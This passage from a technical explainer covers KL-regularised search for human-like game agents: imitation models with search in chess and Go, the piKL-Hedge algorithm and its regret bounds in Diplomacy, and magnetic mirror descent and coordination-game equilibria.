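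Search also improved the probabilities assigned to moves other than the first choice. Cross-entropy, the average of −log π(a) over the moves people played, fell from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia1900 and from 1.388 to 1.359 for the Go model (lower is better). Visit counts cannot be used as π in this measure, because a human move with no visits would make it infinite. Jacob and colleagues instead calculated π from the formula, using the values found by the search. Grill and colleagues had already found that choosing moves from the exact solution works better than using visit counts, especially with few playouts.

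Jacob and colleagues report that Reid McIlroy-Young's team, which created Maia, had reached the opposite conclusion about search in 2020, when adding MCTS with a standard engine's parameters made human moves significantly harder to predict. Engine developers tune those parameters to win games. In the table, search at c = 0.5 made all four models less accurate, and Maia1100 lost 3.7 points, even though this setting produced the highest scores in the games played by Maia1900 and the Go model. The two findings are compatible because search can help or harm prediction, depending on how strongly it favours human moves.

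### Playing strength

Several settings made the agent both stronger and more human-like. At c = 1, Maia1900 with search scored 92% against Maia1900 without it and also predicted human moves better. Randomness could explain part of such a margin, since both sides sampled their moves and the model without search may have sampled weak moves more often. To check this, Jacob and colleagues repeated the games with both sides favouring their most likely moves more strongly. The score fell from 72% to 62% at c = 10, but only from 88% to 86% at c = 2.

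They played no games against humans. Their results show that search makes an imitation model much stronger, but leave open whether the model then plays at the level of the people it imitates.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with Allie, a chess model that builds on the work of Jacob and colleagues. They trained it on 91 million fast games from Lichess to predict the next move, the time a person would spend on it and the result of the game. The search uses Allie's predictions of the result as its value function, so it relies only on what Allie learned from human games. In one version, the number of playouts is proportional to the predicted thinking time and averages 50.

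Search removed most of the shortfall against strong players. Without search, Allie is the imitation policy mentioned earlier, which performed at only 2136 against opponents rated about 2500. With search, it performed at 2318 using 50 playouts per move and at 2528 using a variable number. Against players rated about 1100, the two versions with search performed at 1180 and 1196, slightly too strong for beginners. Averaged over all rating groups, the gap between Allie's performance and its opponents' ratings fell from 127 points without search to 49 with the variable number of playouts.

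Varying the number of playouts, N, also varies the penalty weight, λ. Since λ is roughly c/√N, quadrupling N halves the penalty weight. Allie therefore departs furthest from its imitation policy where it predicts people would think longest, which may partly explain why this version did better than the version with a fixed number of playouts.

These large differences in strength hardly appear in prediction accuracy. Allie matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with either kind of search. The version with a variable number of playouts had an advantage only at ratings of about 2300 and above. One likely reason is that a few blunders can decide a game but barely change the percentage of moves predicted correctly. Zhang and colleagues also took their search settings from AlphaZero, so tuning c for prediction might have produced a larger gain.

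### Does search still help better imitation models?

Since 2020, improvements in imitation have raised prediction accuracy far more than search has. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate Maia models with a single model for all skill levels. Maia-3 (2026) uses the previous seven positions and both players' ratings, and its design reflects the geometry of the board. Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess games.

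| Model | Search | Human moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the model nearest the player's rating | No | 51.6 |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0 |
| Allie | No | 55.7 |
| Allie | Yes | 55.9 |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1 |

Maia-3 does better without search than Allie does with it, and has less than a quarter as many parameters. Maia-3 may still gain from search, though. The closest test of this is Carlson's experiment, described earlier, which used engine evaluations to correct a smaller version of Maia-3.

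The correction resembles the penalised policy, although Carlson did not use a KL penalty. A small network calculates an adjustment δ(a) for each of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, and the corrected policy is proportional to τ(a) exp(δ(a)). The best policy under the ordinary KL penalty has Q(a)/λ in place of δ(a). Because the network learns the adjustment from human games, the engine's influence can vary between positions, whereas a fixed λ gives the engine the same weight in every position.

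Search information clearly helped to predict elite players' moves. In fast games by players rated above 3000, the correction raised top-1 accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. To measure the engine's contribution, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions of the correction on the same data, one with engine evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced prediction error by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. Without them, the correction improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. Replacing Stockfish with an engine descended from AlphaZero gave almost the same results for players below 3000 and a somewhat smaller gain for those above.

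The evidence is much weaker for players rated below 2800. For those rated 2500 to 2800, the correction reduced error by less than 1% overall, but Carlson had calculated engine evaluations only for this group's slower games, a small minority. In slower games by players rated 2700 to 2800, the error fell by 6.8%. Part of that drop may be because Maia-3 learned only from fast games, so its predictions for slow games had more error to correct. There were no engine evaluations for players below 2500, so the experiment cannot show whether search would help predict ordinary players' moves.

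Carlson's tests in Go include amateurs, but only strong ones. The tests start from a network that KataGo released in 2024, trained on games by people of all ranks. According to the release notes, its predictions without search are like a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (calculating ahead), and they are less accurate for the highest amateur ranks. Carlson nevertheless found that search made almost no difference for strong amateurs, while it reduced prediction error by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for professional games from 2025. The earlier professionals had no superhuman Go engines to study, so the benefit cannot come only from players memorising engine moves. It fits the simpler explanation that professionals calculate more than the imitation network can capture.

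## The piKL-Hedge algorithm and its regret bound

In Diplomacy, all seven players reveal their written orders at the same time. The tree search used in chess and Go cannot handle simultaneous moves, so Jacob and colleagues instead added the KL penalty to Hedge, producing piKL-Hedge. The penalty keeps the player's policy close to human behaviour and changes how fast regret can grow.

### Why simultaneous moves rule out tree search

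In chess, a move leads to a known position, which the opponent sees before replying. When all players move at once, the position that follows a move also depends on what the others do. The move's value is therefore undefined until the other players' policies are specified, and those policies depend on the player's own.

Adding the players to the tree one after another does not help. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who chooses second in the tree can beat every move, so all three look like certain losses. If the opponent chooses first, all three look like certain wins. Neither tree leads to the best policy, which is to play each move a third of the time. Bakhtin and colleagues call Monte Carlo tree search unsound for such games, and add that the best Diplomacy policy may also have to be random to avoid being predictable.

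Regret minimisation treats all the players alike. It simulates the same turn many times, and each player adapts to what the others have done so far. Poker programs had already succeeded with this approach. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) applied it to Diplomacy, a large game that also involves cooperation. Their agent looked one turn ahead using regret matching, an algorithm related to Hedge, with networks trained on human games. The human policy supplied the candidate actions, but the search did not favour the more human-like ones.

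The method also avoids evaluating every combination of actions, of which there are about 22 billion when seven players each have 30 candidates. In each simulated round, every player draws one action, and the search evaluates each player's 30 candidates against the actions the other six drew, which takes at most 210 evaluations.

### The algorithm

Each player has an anchor policy τ, a penalty weight λ and a learning rate η. Before the first round, the player sets S(a), the total payoff of each action a, to zero. Round t then has three steps:

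1. Calculate the average past payoff Q(a) = S(a)/(t − 1) and set the policy to

   π_t(a) ∝ exp{ (Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ) }, where κ = 1/(η(t − 1)).

In the first round, when there are no past payoffs, piKL-Hedge gives every action the same probability. In each round t, it draws an action from π_t while the other players draw theirs. Then, for every action a, including those not drawn, it calculates the payoff a would have earned against the others' actions and adds it to S(a).

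After the last round, Jacob and colleagues average the policies from all the rounds, and the agent draws its real move from that average.

With λ = 0 the update is ordinary Hedge, and with a very large λ it returns the anchor from the second round onwards. In between, the policy is proportional to [τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)]^(λ/(κ + λ)), where the bracketed term is the unnormalised solution of the single-decision problem. The exponent is less than one, so early policies are closer to uniform than that solution, but it approaches one as κ falls.

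In the narrow road example described earlier, each driver earns 2 if both keep left, 1 if both keep right and 0 otherwise. Suppose local people keep right 90% of the time, so the anchor is 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right, and let λ = η = 1. The other driver keeps right, then left, then right.

| Round | Other driver | Payoff of left, right | Average payoff before the round | piKL-Hedge: left, right | Hedge: left, right |
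|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0, 1 | – | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | Left | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| 3 | Right | 0, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.24, 0.76 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.16, 0.84 | 0.50, 0.50 |

In round 2, κ = 1. The exponent is (0 + log 0.1)/2 = −1.15 for left and (1 + log 0.9)/2 = 0.45 for right. Exponentiating gives 0.32 and 1.56, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.17 and 0.83.

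In round 3, κ = 0.5. Left has now earned more on average, and the exponents are (1 + log 0.1)/1.5 = −0.87 for left and (0.5 + log 0.9)/1.5 = 0.26 for right. Hedge now favours left, but piKL-Hedge still keeps right about three-quarters of the time. People keep right nine times as often as left, so left would become the more probable action only if its average reward exceeded right's by more than λ log 9, or about 2.2.

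In their experiments, Bakhtin and colleagues set κ = 3S_t/(10√t) after t rounds, where S_t is the standard deviation of the player's payoffs so far. This κ falls more slowly than it would with a fixed η. The theorems below assume a fixed η, so they do not directly cover this schedule.

### Deriving the update

piKL-Hedge is a case of follow-the-regularised-leader, the family of algorithms that also includes Hedge. Write

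U_t(π) = Σ π(a) u_t(a) − λ D(π‖τ)

for the regularised utility of policy π in round t, where u_t(a) is the payoff of action a against the others' actions in that round. At the start of round t, the player chooses the policy that maximises

U_1(π) + … + U_{t−1}(π) + H(π)/η,

where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy. In the usual terminology the regulariser is negative entropy, and the algorithm subtracts it after dividing by η.

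This objective contains two regularisers. The KL penalty is part of the player's utility and counts in every round. The entropy bonus steadies the early rounds and counts only once, so its influence fades as the rounds accumulate.

Collecting terms turns the objective into

Σ π(a) [S(a) + (t − 1)λ log τ(a)] − [(t − 1)λ + 1/η] Σ π(a) log π(a).

The policy π(a) ∝ exp(w(a)/c) maximises Σ π(a)w(a) − c Σ π(a) log π(a), by the same argument as for a single decision. Dividing w and c by t − 1 gives the update in step 1.

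Jacob and colleagues print the algorithm with t in place of t − 1 in the terms containing λ. Their version therefore counts the penalty one more time than the derivation does, and its first policy lies between uniform and the anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues' version agrees with the derivation.

### Why regret grows only logarithmically

Let M be the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. In Hedge with a fixed η, each round, however late, can change the exponents by up to ηM. Opponents can exploit this movement, which can add regret of order ηT over T rounds. A smaller η reduces this regret, but the player then takes longer to move away from the uniform policy, which can add (log n)/η to the regret with n actions. The best trade-off sets η proportional to 1/√T and gives regret of order √T.

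The penalty makes the policy change less from round to round. In piKL-Hedge, the exponent is an average payoff divided by at least λ, plus a term for the anchor. One more payoff changes an average over t rounds by at most M/t, so it changes the exponent by an amount of order M/(λt). The regret added in each round shrinks in the same proportion, so total regret grows at most roughly as log T, the approximate value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T.

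A full proof takes four steps. It rearranges the argument of Bakhtin and colleagues and corrects some slips in it.

The objective becomes more sharply peaked with each round. The policy π_{t+1} maximises the total regularised utility of the first t rounds plus the entropy bonus. The identity used to solve the single-decision problem implies that any other policy π falls short of this maximum by exactly c_t D(π‖π_{t+1}), where c_t = λt + 1/η. Each round adds λ to c_t because its utility is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount. In Hedge, the corresponding coefficient stays at 1/η.

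**Foresight removes almost all regret.** Imagine a player who knows the payoffs of each round in advance and uses π_{t+1} in round t. Adding up the maxima round by round shows that, for any fixed policy π,

Σ U_t(π) ≤ (log n)/η + Σ [U_t(π_{t+1}) − c_{t−1} D(π_{t+1}‖π_t)].

The subtracted term appears because π_{t+1} was not the best policy for the rounds before t. Bounding the real player's regret still requires comparing U_t(π_{t+1}) with U_t(π_t).

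The difference between those two utilities contains λD(π_t‖τ) − λD(π_{t+1}‖τ). When we sum these terms over all rounds, all but the first and last cancel, which leaves at most λD(π_1‖τ). This equals λD(uniform‖τ) because the first policy is uniform.

**The difference in reward is small.** Let x be the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities from π_t to π_{t+1}. Playing π_{t+1} instead of π_t in round t can raise the expected reward by at most Mx/2. By Pinsker's inequality, D(π_{t+1}‖π_t) is at least x²/2. The round therefore contributes at most Mx/2 − c_{t−1}x²/2, which is at most M²/(8c_{t−1}).

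Adding everything up gives

regret ≤ (log n)/η + λD(uniform‖τ) + (M²/8) Σ 1/(λ(t − 1) + 1/η),

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. In the driving example, the player's expected reward over the first three rounds is 1.59 and the penalties come to 0.62. Both actions would have earned 2 in total, so the best fixed policy is the anchor, which earns 2 without any penalty. The regularised regret is about 1.03, and the bound is 2.12. Half of the regret equals the penalty of 0.51 on the uniform policy in the first round.

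The sum in the last term is at most ηT, which leads to the familiar √T bound when η is small. Alternatively, each term after the first is at most 1/(λ(t − 1)), and those terms add up to no more than (1 + log T)/λ. The first round can never contribute more than M, however large η is. For any η, therefore,

regret ≤ (log n)/η + λD(uniform‖τ) + M + M²(1 + log T)/(8λ).

This bound holds even when η is infinite, which makes κ zero and removes the entropy bonus. With κ = 0, Hedge always plays the action that has earned the most so far, which an adversary can exploit in every round. In piKL-Hedge, the KL penalty still keeps the policy random and stops it from changing abruptly.

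### The textbook proof and the two published bounds

A standard theorem already gives logarithmic regret for strongly concave utilities, but it does not apply here. It bounds the cost of each round by the slope of the utility multiplied by the distance the policy moves, and so requires a limit on the slope. The derivative of −λD(π‖τ) with respect to π(a) is

−λ[log(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1],

which grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero. Bakhtin and colleagues give this as the reason that they needed a more sophisticated analysis. The utilities themselves also have no common bound, since a single action can incur a penalty as large as λB. Here B is the anchor bound, the largest value of log(1/τ(a)) over the player's actions.

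Jacob and colleagues' proof keeps the textbook structure but measures slopes differently. It weights the squared slope in each direction by the probability π(a). The dangerous quantity becomes π(a)(log π(a))², which never exceeds 1, because the probability shrinks faster than the squared logarithm grows. In the matching measure of distance, successive policies differ by at most √3e/(λtη), where e ≈ 2.72. Their bound is

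regret ≤ (log n)/η + [3e(1 + log T)/(λη)] × (M + λB + λ√n).

The regret bound holds only if η is at most 1/(λB + 2M). This condition ensures that a single round never changes the difference between two actions' exponents by more than 1. If the anchor gives even one action a very low probability, B is large, which lowers the maximum permitted η and increases the regret bound.

Bakhtin and colleagues avoid the slope of the penalty by letting the penalties cancel, as in the third step above. Up to constants, their bound is

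regret ≤ M² × min{(log T)/λ, ηT} + (log n)/η + λD(uniform‖τ).

This bound holds for any step size η and replaces B with a divergence that depends on the average of log(1/τ(a)) over all actions, so one very improbable action matters less.

The last term of the bound has the wrong sign in the preprint of their paper. If there is one round and every payoff is zero, the anchor incurs no penalty while the uniform first policy incurs λD(uniform‖τ), so the player's regret is positive, but the bound as printed could be negative. The proof also omits the factor of ½ from Pinsker's inequality, so the first term's coefficient is half what it should be. A step that uses the convexity of the KL divergence has λt where the correct calculation gives λ(t − 1). None of these errors changes the logarithmic rate.

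The bounds differ greatly in practice. The table gives upper bounds on total regret for 10,000 rounds, 30 actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and an anchor whose smallest probability is 0.0001, so that B is about 9.2. The 2022 bound uses the corrected constants, and η is chosen to suit each column.

| λ | 2021 bound | 2022 bound, log T form | 2022 bound, √T form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,000 | 14 | 131 |
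| 0.01 | 20,000 | 129 | 130 |
| 0.001 | 170,000 | 1,280 | 130 |

At λ = 0.1, the 2022 bound is about 0.0014 per round, compared with 0.6 for the 2021 bound. At the two smaller weights, the 2021 bound exceeds the maximum possible regret, so it provides no information after 10,000 rounds.

The table also shows that the logarithmic rate is useful only when the penalty is fairly strong. At λ = 0.001, the log T form is better than the √T form only after more than two million rounds. Jacob and colleagues used this weight for one of their agents in Diplomacy, where scores also run from 0 to 1. For such small weights, Bakhtin and colleagues recommend the √T form, with η proportional to 1/√T. All these figures are for the worst possible opponents, and regret may be much lower against players who are not trying to exploit the algorithm.

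### What "no-regret under a modified utility" means

Bakhtin and colleagues describe their method as a no-regret algorithm "under a modified utility function", which is the regularised utility U_t. The algorithm guarantees that, whatever the other players do, the player's average regularised utility will in the long run be at least as high as that of the best fixed policy. The penalty applies to the fixed policy too, so a policy that earns a high reward by ignoring human habits may have a low regularised utility, and the player need not match its reward.

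Suppose the benchmark is to play one action a in every round, which incurs a penalty of λ log(1/τ(a)) each time. Writing r_t for the player's expected reward in round t and R for the regularised regret after T rounds, the guarantee says that

Σ u_t(a) − λT log(1/τ(a)) ≤ Σ [r_t − λD(π_t‖τ)] + R,

and therefore [Σ u_t(a) − Σ r_t]/T ≤ λB + R/T.

As T grows, R/T goes to zero but λB does not, so average regret in raw reward can remain as large as λB.

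Such large losses do occur. In the three-action example from the discussion of the penalised objective, the best action earns 1, but the optimal policy at λ = 0.25 earns 0.48. If the payoffs are the same in every round, piKL-Hedge converges to that policy. Its regularised regret per round then goes to zero, while its raw regret per round approaches 0.52.

The loss can also come close to the limit, λB. Suppose the better of two actions earns 0.7 more in every round, but people choose it with probability 0.0001. At λ = 0.1, the player ends up choosing it about 10% of the time and loses 0.63 per round, compared with a limit of 0.92. As the better action becomes rarer in the anchor, the ratio of the worst possible loss to λB approaches 1. The loss would disappear entirely only if λ shrank towards zero as the rounds accumulated, and the player would then no longer be tied to human behaviour.

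A more reassuring result follows from using the anchor itself as the benchmark. The anchor incurs no penalty, so the guarantee becomes

average reward of the player ≥ average reward of the anchor + λ × average divergence − R/T.

In the long run, the player therefore earns at least as much raw reward as the imitation policy would have earned against the same actions by the others. Since the two average rewards can differ by at most M, the average divergence is at most (M + R/T)/λ. Jacob and colleagues prove this bound for the divergence of the player's average policy, which is never larger than the average divergence.

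The limit on divergence is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it allows up to 10 nats in the long run. If the anchor's smallest probability is 0.0001, the divergence can't exceed 9.2 nats anyway, so the theorem adds no constraint in that case.

The guarantee also applies only to the simulated rounds of a single turn, not to the results of whole games of Diplomacy. The payoffs in those rounds come from a value network, and the benchmark can use only the candidate actions. If the network misjudges a position, or the best action is not among the candidates, the player may have no regret in the simulation and still make a bad move.

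### Regret from not knowing the rewards

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports logarithmic regret under a KL penalty, but for a different problem. It studies contextual bandits, in which a learner repeatedly sees a situation, chooses an action and observes only that action's reward, and Markov decision processes, in which actions also affect later situations. The rewards follow a fixed rule that the learner does not know. Regret there measures how much worse the learner does, because it has to learn, than one who knew the best penalised policy from the start.

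The proposed algorithms rely on optimism. They add a bonus to the estimated reward of actions they have little information about, so that they try those actions often enough. Their regret grows as log T, rather than the usual √T. For Markov decision processes, the bound also depends more heavily on the number of steps in each episode, and the paper leaves improving this to future work.

The penalty helps for a related reason. As shown earlier, a policy π falls short of the best penalised policy π* by λD(π‖π*). When the two policies are close, this divergence is proportional to the square of the difference between them. If the estimated rewards are wrong by a small amount ε, the loss is of order ε²/λ, whereas without a penalty it can be of order ε. Estimates from t observations typically have errors of order 1/√t, so the loss in round t is of order 1/(λt) and the total again grows as log T.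 With a very weak penalty, regret returns to order √T, as it does for piKL-Hedge.

Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. piKL-Hedge can calculate the payoff of every action after each round, including those it did not play, so it never has to explore. It does not know how the other players will behave, but its bound holds even if they change their behaviour to exploit it. The optimistic algorithms have to learn the rewards by trying actions, and their analysis relies on the rule that generates those rewards staying fixed, so it would not apply to a player whose opponents adapt.

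Games can involve both difficulties. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) considers two players who move simultaneously over a fixed number of steps, with one player's reward equal to the other's loss. The objective includes a KL penalty, but the learner has only a fixed set of recorded data and cannot collect more by playing. The main source of error is therefore missing data. In the Diplomacy search, the corresponding error is in the value network, and running piKL-Hedge for more rounds does not reduce it.

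## What equilibrium the players reach

The regret bound applies to a single player, whatever the others do. When every player runs piKL-Hedge, there is also a limit, in every game, on how far each player's policy strays from the anchor. The theorems showing that the policies converge apply only to games with exactly two players whose interests are opposed.

### Closeness to the anchor

The previous section gave a long-run upper bound of M/λ nats on the divergence of a player's average policy from the anchor, where M is the range of payoffs. Jacob and colleagues write that the divergence tends to M/λ, but their proof gives only the upper bound. For example, if every action always earns the same payoff, piKL-Hedge converges to the anchor and the divergence goes to zero.

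The formula for the policy gives a tighter limit on divergence from the anchor when the penalty is heavy. In late rounds κ is close to zero, so the policy is close to τ(a) exp(θQ(a))/Z, where θ = 1/λ and Q(a) is the average past payoff of action a. As θ increases from zero with Q held fixed, the divergence grows at a rate of θ times the variance of Q(a) under the policy. The variance of a quantity with range M is at most M²/4, so the divergence is at most θ²M²/8, or M²/(8λ²). This is smaller than M/λ when λ > M/8. With M = 1 and λ = 1, the limit is 0.125 nats instead of 1.

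### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game, in which each player's payoff is the reward minus the penalty. The regularised game is not zero-sum, because both players can incur penalties, but the argument given earlier for Hedge still works if we add that KL divergence is convex. Convexity ensures that the penalty on an average policy is never larger than the average of the penalties in the separate rounds. When both players switch to their average policies, their rewards still sum to zero and their total penalty cannot rise. So if both have little regret, neither can gain much by deviating.

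Jacob and colleagues show that after T rounds with n actions each, with probability at least 1 − δ, neither player can gain more than

(R₁ + R₂)/T + M √(32 log(2n/δ)/T),

where R₁ and R₂ are the players' regularised regrets. The second term allows for chance, since each player observes the opponent's sampled actions and never the policy behind them. It is usually much the larger of the two. With 30 actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.17, while at λ = 0.1 the 2022 regret bound makes the first term less than 0.003. Both terms go to zero as the rounds accumulate. The regularised game has only one equilibrium, so the averages must converge to it.

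That equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalties. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Here ε is at most λB, by the same argument as for raw regret. Switching to an action a raises the expected reward by at most the extra penalty, which is at most λ log(1/τ(a)).

If people choose the rarest action once in a million times, B is about 13.8, and at λ = 0.01 the possible gain is at most 0.14, which is substantial when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.1, the limit exceeds the whole range of rewards. But only the player's best response matters, and people may choose it much more often than the rarest action. If they choose it 10% of the time, the possible gain at λ = 0.01 is at most 0.023.

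### Quantal response equilibrium

With a uniform anchor, each player's equilibrium policy is π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected reward against an opponent who chooses in the same way. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995 to describe people who make large mistakes less often than small ones. Jacob and colleagues regard piKL-Hedge as a generalisation because it assumes that people would follow the anchor if rewards made no difference, rather than choose completely at random.

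Their example is Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide coins among several fields. The player who puts more coins on a field wins it, and the player who wins more fields wins the game. With 10 coins and three fields, there are 66 possible divisions. As λ increased, piKL-Hedge moved towards choosing among them at random, and its policy became more exploitable, meaning that an opponent who knew it could win more. A completely random player is easy to exploit because dividing the coins 4, 3 and 3 beats 33 of the 66 divisions, draws with 21 and loses to 12. At small λ, the theorem limits the possible gain to λ log 66, or about 4.2λ.

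### Convergence of the last policy

With ordinary Hedge, the players' policies may keep cycling even though their averages converge. Averaging is easy with 30 candidate actions but awkward when a neural network represents the policy, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games with the KL penalty, the policies in the latest round converge to the regularised equilibrium as well as the averages, so averaging is unnecessary.

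Their proof follows a quantity called a potential. Write π* for a player's equilibrium policy and c_t = λt + 1/η, as in the regret proof. With the same λ for both players, the potential in round t is the sum over the players of

c_{t−1} D(π*‖π_t) + λ D(π_t‖τ).

Three things affect the potential between one round and the next:

- **The pull of the penalty.** Each update moves a player towards higher regularised utility. When we add up the effects on the two players, the rewards cancel, since one player's gain is the other's loss. The curvature of the penalties remains, and it draws both policies towards the equilibrium. This reduces the potential by at least λD(π*‖π_t) per player, which offsets the increase in the coefficient from c_{t−1} to c_t.
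- **Overshooting.** The update reacts to the latest payoffs and may go too far. By the same calculation as in the regret proof, this adds at most M²/(8c_{t−1}) per player.
- **Sampling.** The opponent's sampled action may not be typical of its policy. The resulting error can have either sign and is zero on average.

After T rounds, overshooting has added on the order of (log T)/λ to the expected potential. The coefficient of D(π*‖π_T) has grown to about λT, so the expected divergence shrinks at least as fast as (log T)/(λ²T), apart from constants.

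Bakhtin and colleagues describe the rate as roughly (log T)/(λT), but their full bound contains a second factor of 1/λ, which matters when the penalty is weak. For 10,000 rounds, (log T)/(λ²T) is about 0.09 at λ = 0.1 and about 9 at λ = 0.01. These rates apply to the average over many runs. For a single run, their high-probability bound includes a sampling-error term that shrinks only as 1/√T. The theorem also covers players whose penalty weight varies from round to round, which the next section discusses.

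### Magnetic mirror descent

A closely related algorithm converges much faster when the players can calculate their payoffs exactly. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call it magnetic mirror descent. In each round, the player chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) q_t(a) − λ D(π‖τ) − (1/η) D(π‖π_t),

where q_t(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the opponent's current policy. The first penalty attracts the player to a fixed policy τ, called the magnet, and the second limits the size of each step. The solution is

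π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) τ(a)^{λη} exp(η q_t(a))]^{1/(1 + λη)}.

piKL-Hedge turns out to follow the same rule with a shrinking step. If we start from the uniform policy, replace 1/η in round t by λ(t − 1) + 1/η, and use the payoffs against the opponent's sampled action, we obtain exactly the piKL-Hedge update. The shrinking steps average out the randomness of the samples. Magnetic mirror descent can keep its steps constant because exact payoffs contain no such randomness.

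In a two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs are at most L in absolute value, Sokota and colleagues prove that for any step size η up to λ/L²,

D(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 + λη)^{−t} D(π*‖π_1),

where each divergence is summed over the two players. With L = 1 and the largest permitted step, the bound halves about every 70 rounds at λ = 0.1 and about every 7,000 rounds at λ = 0.01. The researchers suggested that their algorithm might also predict human moves well, given piKL's success, but they did not test it with a human magnet.

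*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) points out that with a fixed magnet, the players reach a regularised equilibrium and remain somewhat exploitable. To get closer to an ordinary Nash equilibrium, Sokota and colleagues tried weakening the penalty over time and, separately, having the magnet follow the current policy with a lag. In small games such as simplified poker, both approaches did about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for such games. According to Holeček and Lisý, a related method called Regularised Nash Dynamics provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. It periodically resets the reference policy to the current one and solves the new regularised game. These methods suit an agent that only has to win, but they would gradually remove the constraint that keeps a human-like agent close to human behaviour.

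A later use is Ataraxos, an agent for the board game Stratego, in which players hide the identities of their pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained it by self-play for a few thousand dollars. Training began with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduced both together. When the regularisation was reduced too quickly, the agent improved rapidly at first but then stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. During a game, Ataraxos estimates the value of each candidate move and takes one more step of magnetic mirror descent before choosing. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. The magnet for its moves is a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece, so the penalty makes the agent less predictable without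 making it play more like a human.

*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) extends the method to games with continuous actions, where it trains the choice among several Gaussians. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) applies it to language models trained on human preferences and reports that the last policy converges to the Nash equilibrium of the game without penalties.

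### A coordination game

When the players share an interest, the regularised game may have several equilibria. Take the two drivers on the narrow road again, but let each earn 1 if both keep to the same side, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise. Both use the same anchor as before, which keeps right 90% of the time. If the other driver keeps right with probability q, keeping right earns q on average and keeping left earns 1 − q. The best policy is therefore to keep right with probability p, where

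log(p/(1 − p)) = log 9 + (2q − 1)/λ.

The first term on the right-hand side comes from the anchor and the second from the reward. Since p rises with q, the two drivers must keep right with the same probability in equilibrium. Otherwise the driver who kept right more often would be responding to a partner who kept right less often, which would contradict the formula. Setting p = q gives the following solutions.

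| λ | Keeping right: wrong convention | Keeping right: tipping point | Keeping right: human convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | less than 0.0001 | 0.44 | more than 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.36 | more than 0.9999 |
| 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.9999 |
| 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.9996 |
| 0.2 | – | – | 0.9992 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.96 |

At λ = 0.1, the drivers can settle on keeping left more than 99.9% of the time. Each then earns a reward of almost 1 but incurs a penalty of about 0.23, compared with 0.01 under the human convention. Both would be better off if they switched to the human convention together, but a driver who switched alone would earn almost nothing.

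The wrong convention disappears when λ exceeds about 0.18. The exact threshold solves s/λ − log((1 + s)/(1 − s)) = log 9, where s = √(1 − 2λ). Against a partner who always keeps left, left remains the more probable choice for any λ below 1/log 9, or about 0.46. The threshold is lower than that because the anchor makes each driver keep right occasionally, which gives the other a reason to do so more often. Suppose that λ = 0.3 and one driver always keeps left. The other's best policy is to keep right 24% of the time. The best reply to that is to keep right 62% of the time, and the best reply to that is 95%. With further replies, the drivers end up keeping right more than 99% of the time.

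Below the threshold, the anchor can still influence which convention the drivers reach. In late rounds, piKL-Hedge responds to how often the other driver has kept right so far. At λ = 0.1, if both have kept right in more than 36% of the rounds, they move towards the human convention. The first policy is uniform, so each driver initially keeps right with 50% probability. This favours the human convention, although a few early choices of left could lead both drivers to keep left instead. At λ = 0.01, the threshold for keeping right is 49%, so the anchor has little influence and chance in the early rounds largely decides the outcome.

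The more consistently people follow a convention, the smaller the penalty needed to eliminate the opposite one. If people keep right 99% of the time, the equilibrium in which drivers keep left disappears above λ = 0.12. If they keep right only 60% of the time, it survives up to about λ = 0.34. A uniform anchor favours neither side, so both conventions are equally good equilibria below λ = 0.5. Above 0.5, the only equilibrium is for each driver to choose a side at random.

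The anchor favours the familiar convention even when another would be better for everyone. In the earlier version of this game, both drivers earn 2 if they keep left and 1 if they keep right. With the same 90% anchor, keeping left stops being an equilibrium once λ exceeds about 0.39. At λ = 0.4, each driver gets a regularised utility of 0.95 in the only remaining equilibrium, but would get 1.08 after the penalty if both always kept left.

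### Why the theorems do not cover Diplomacy

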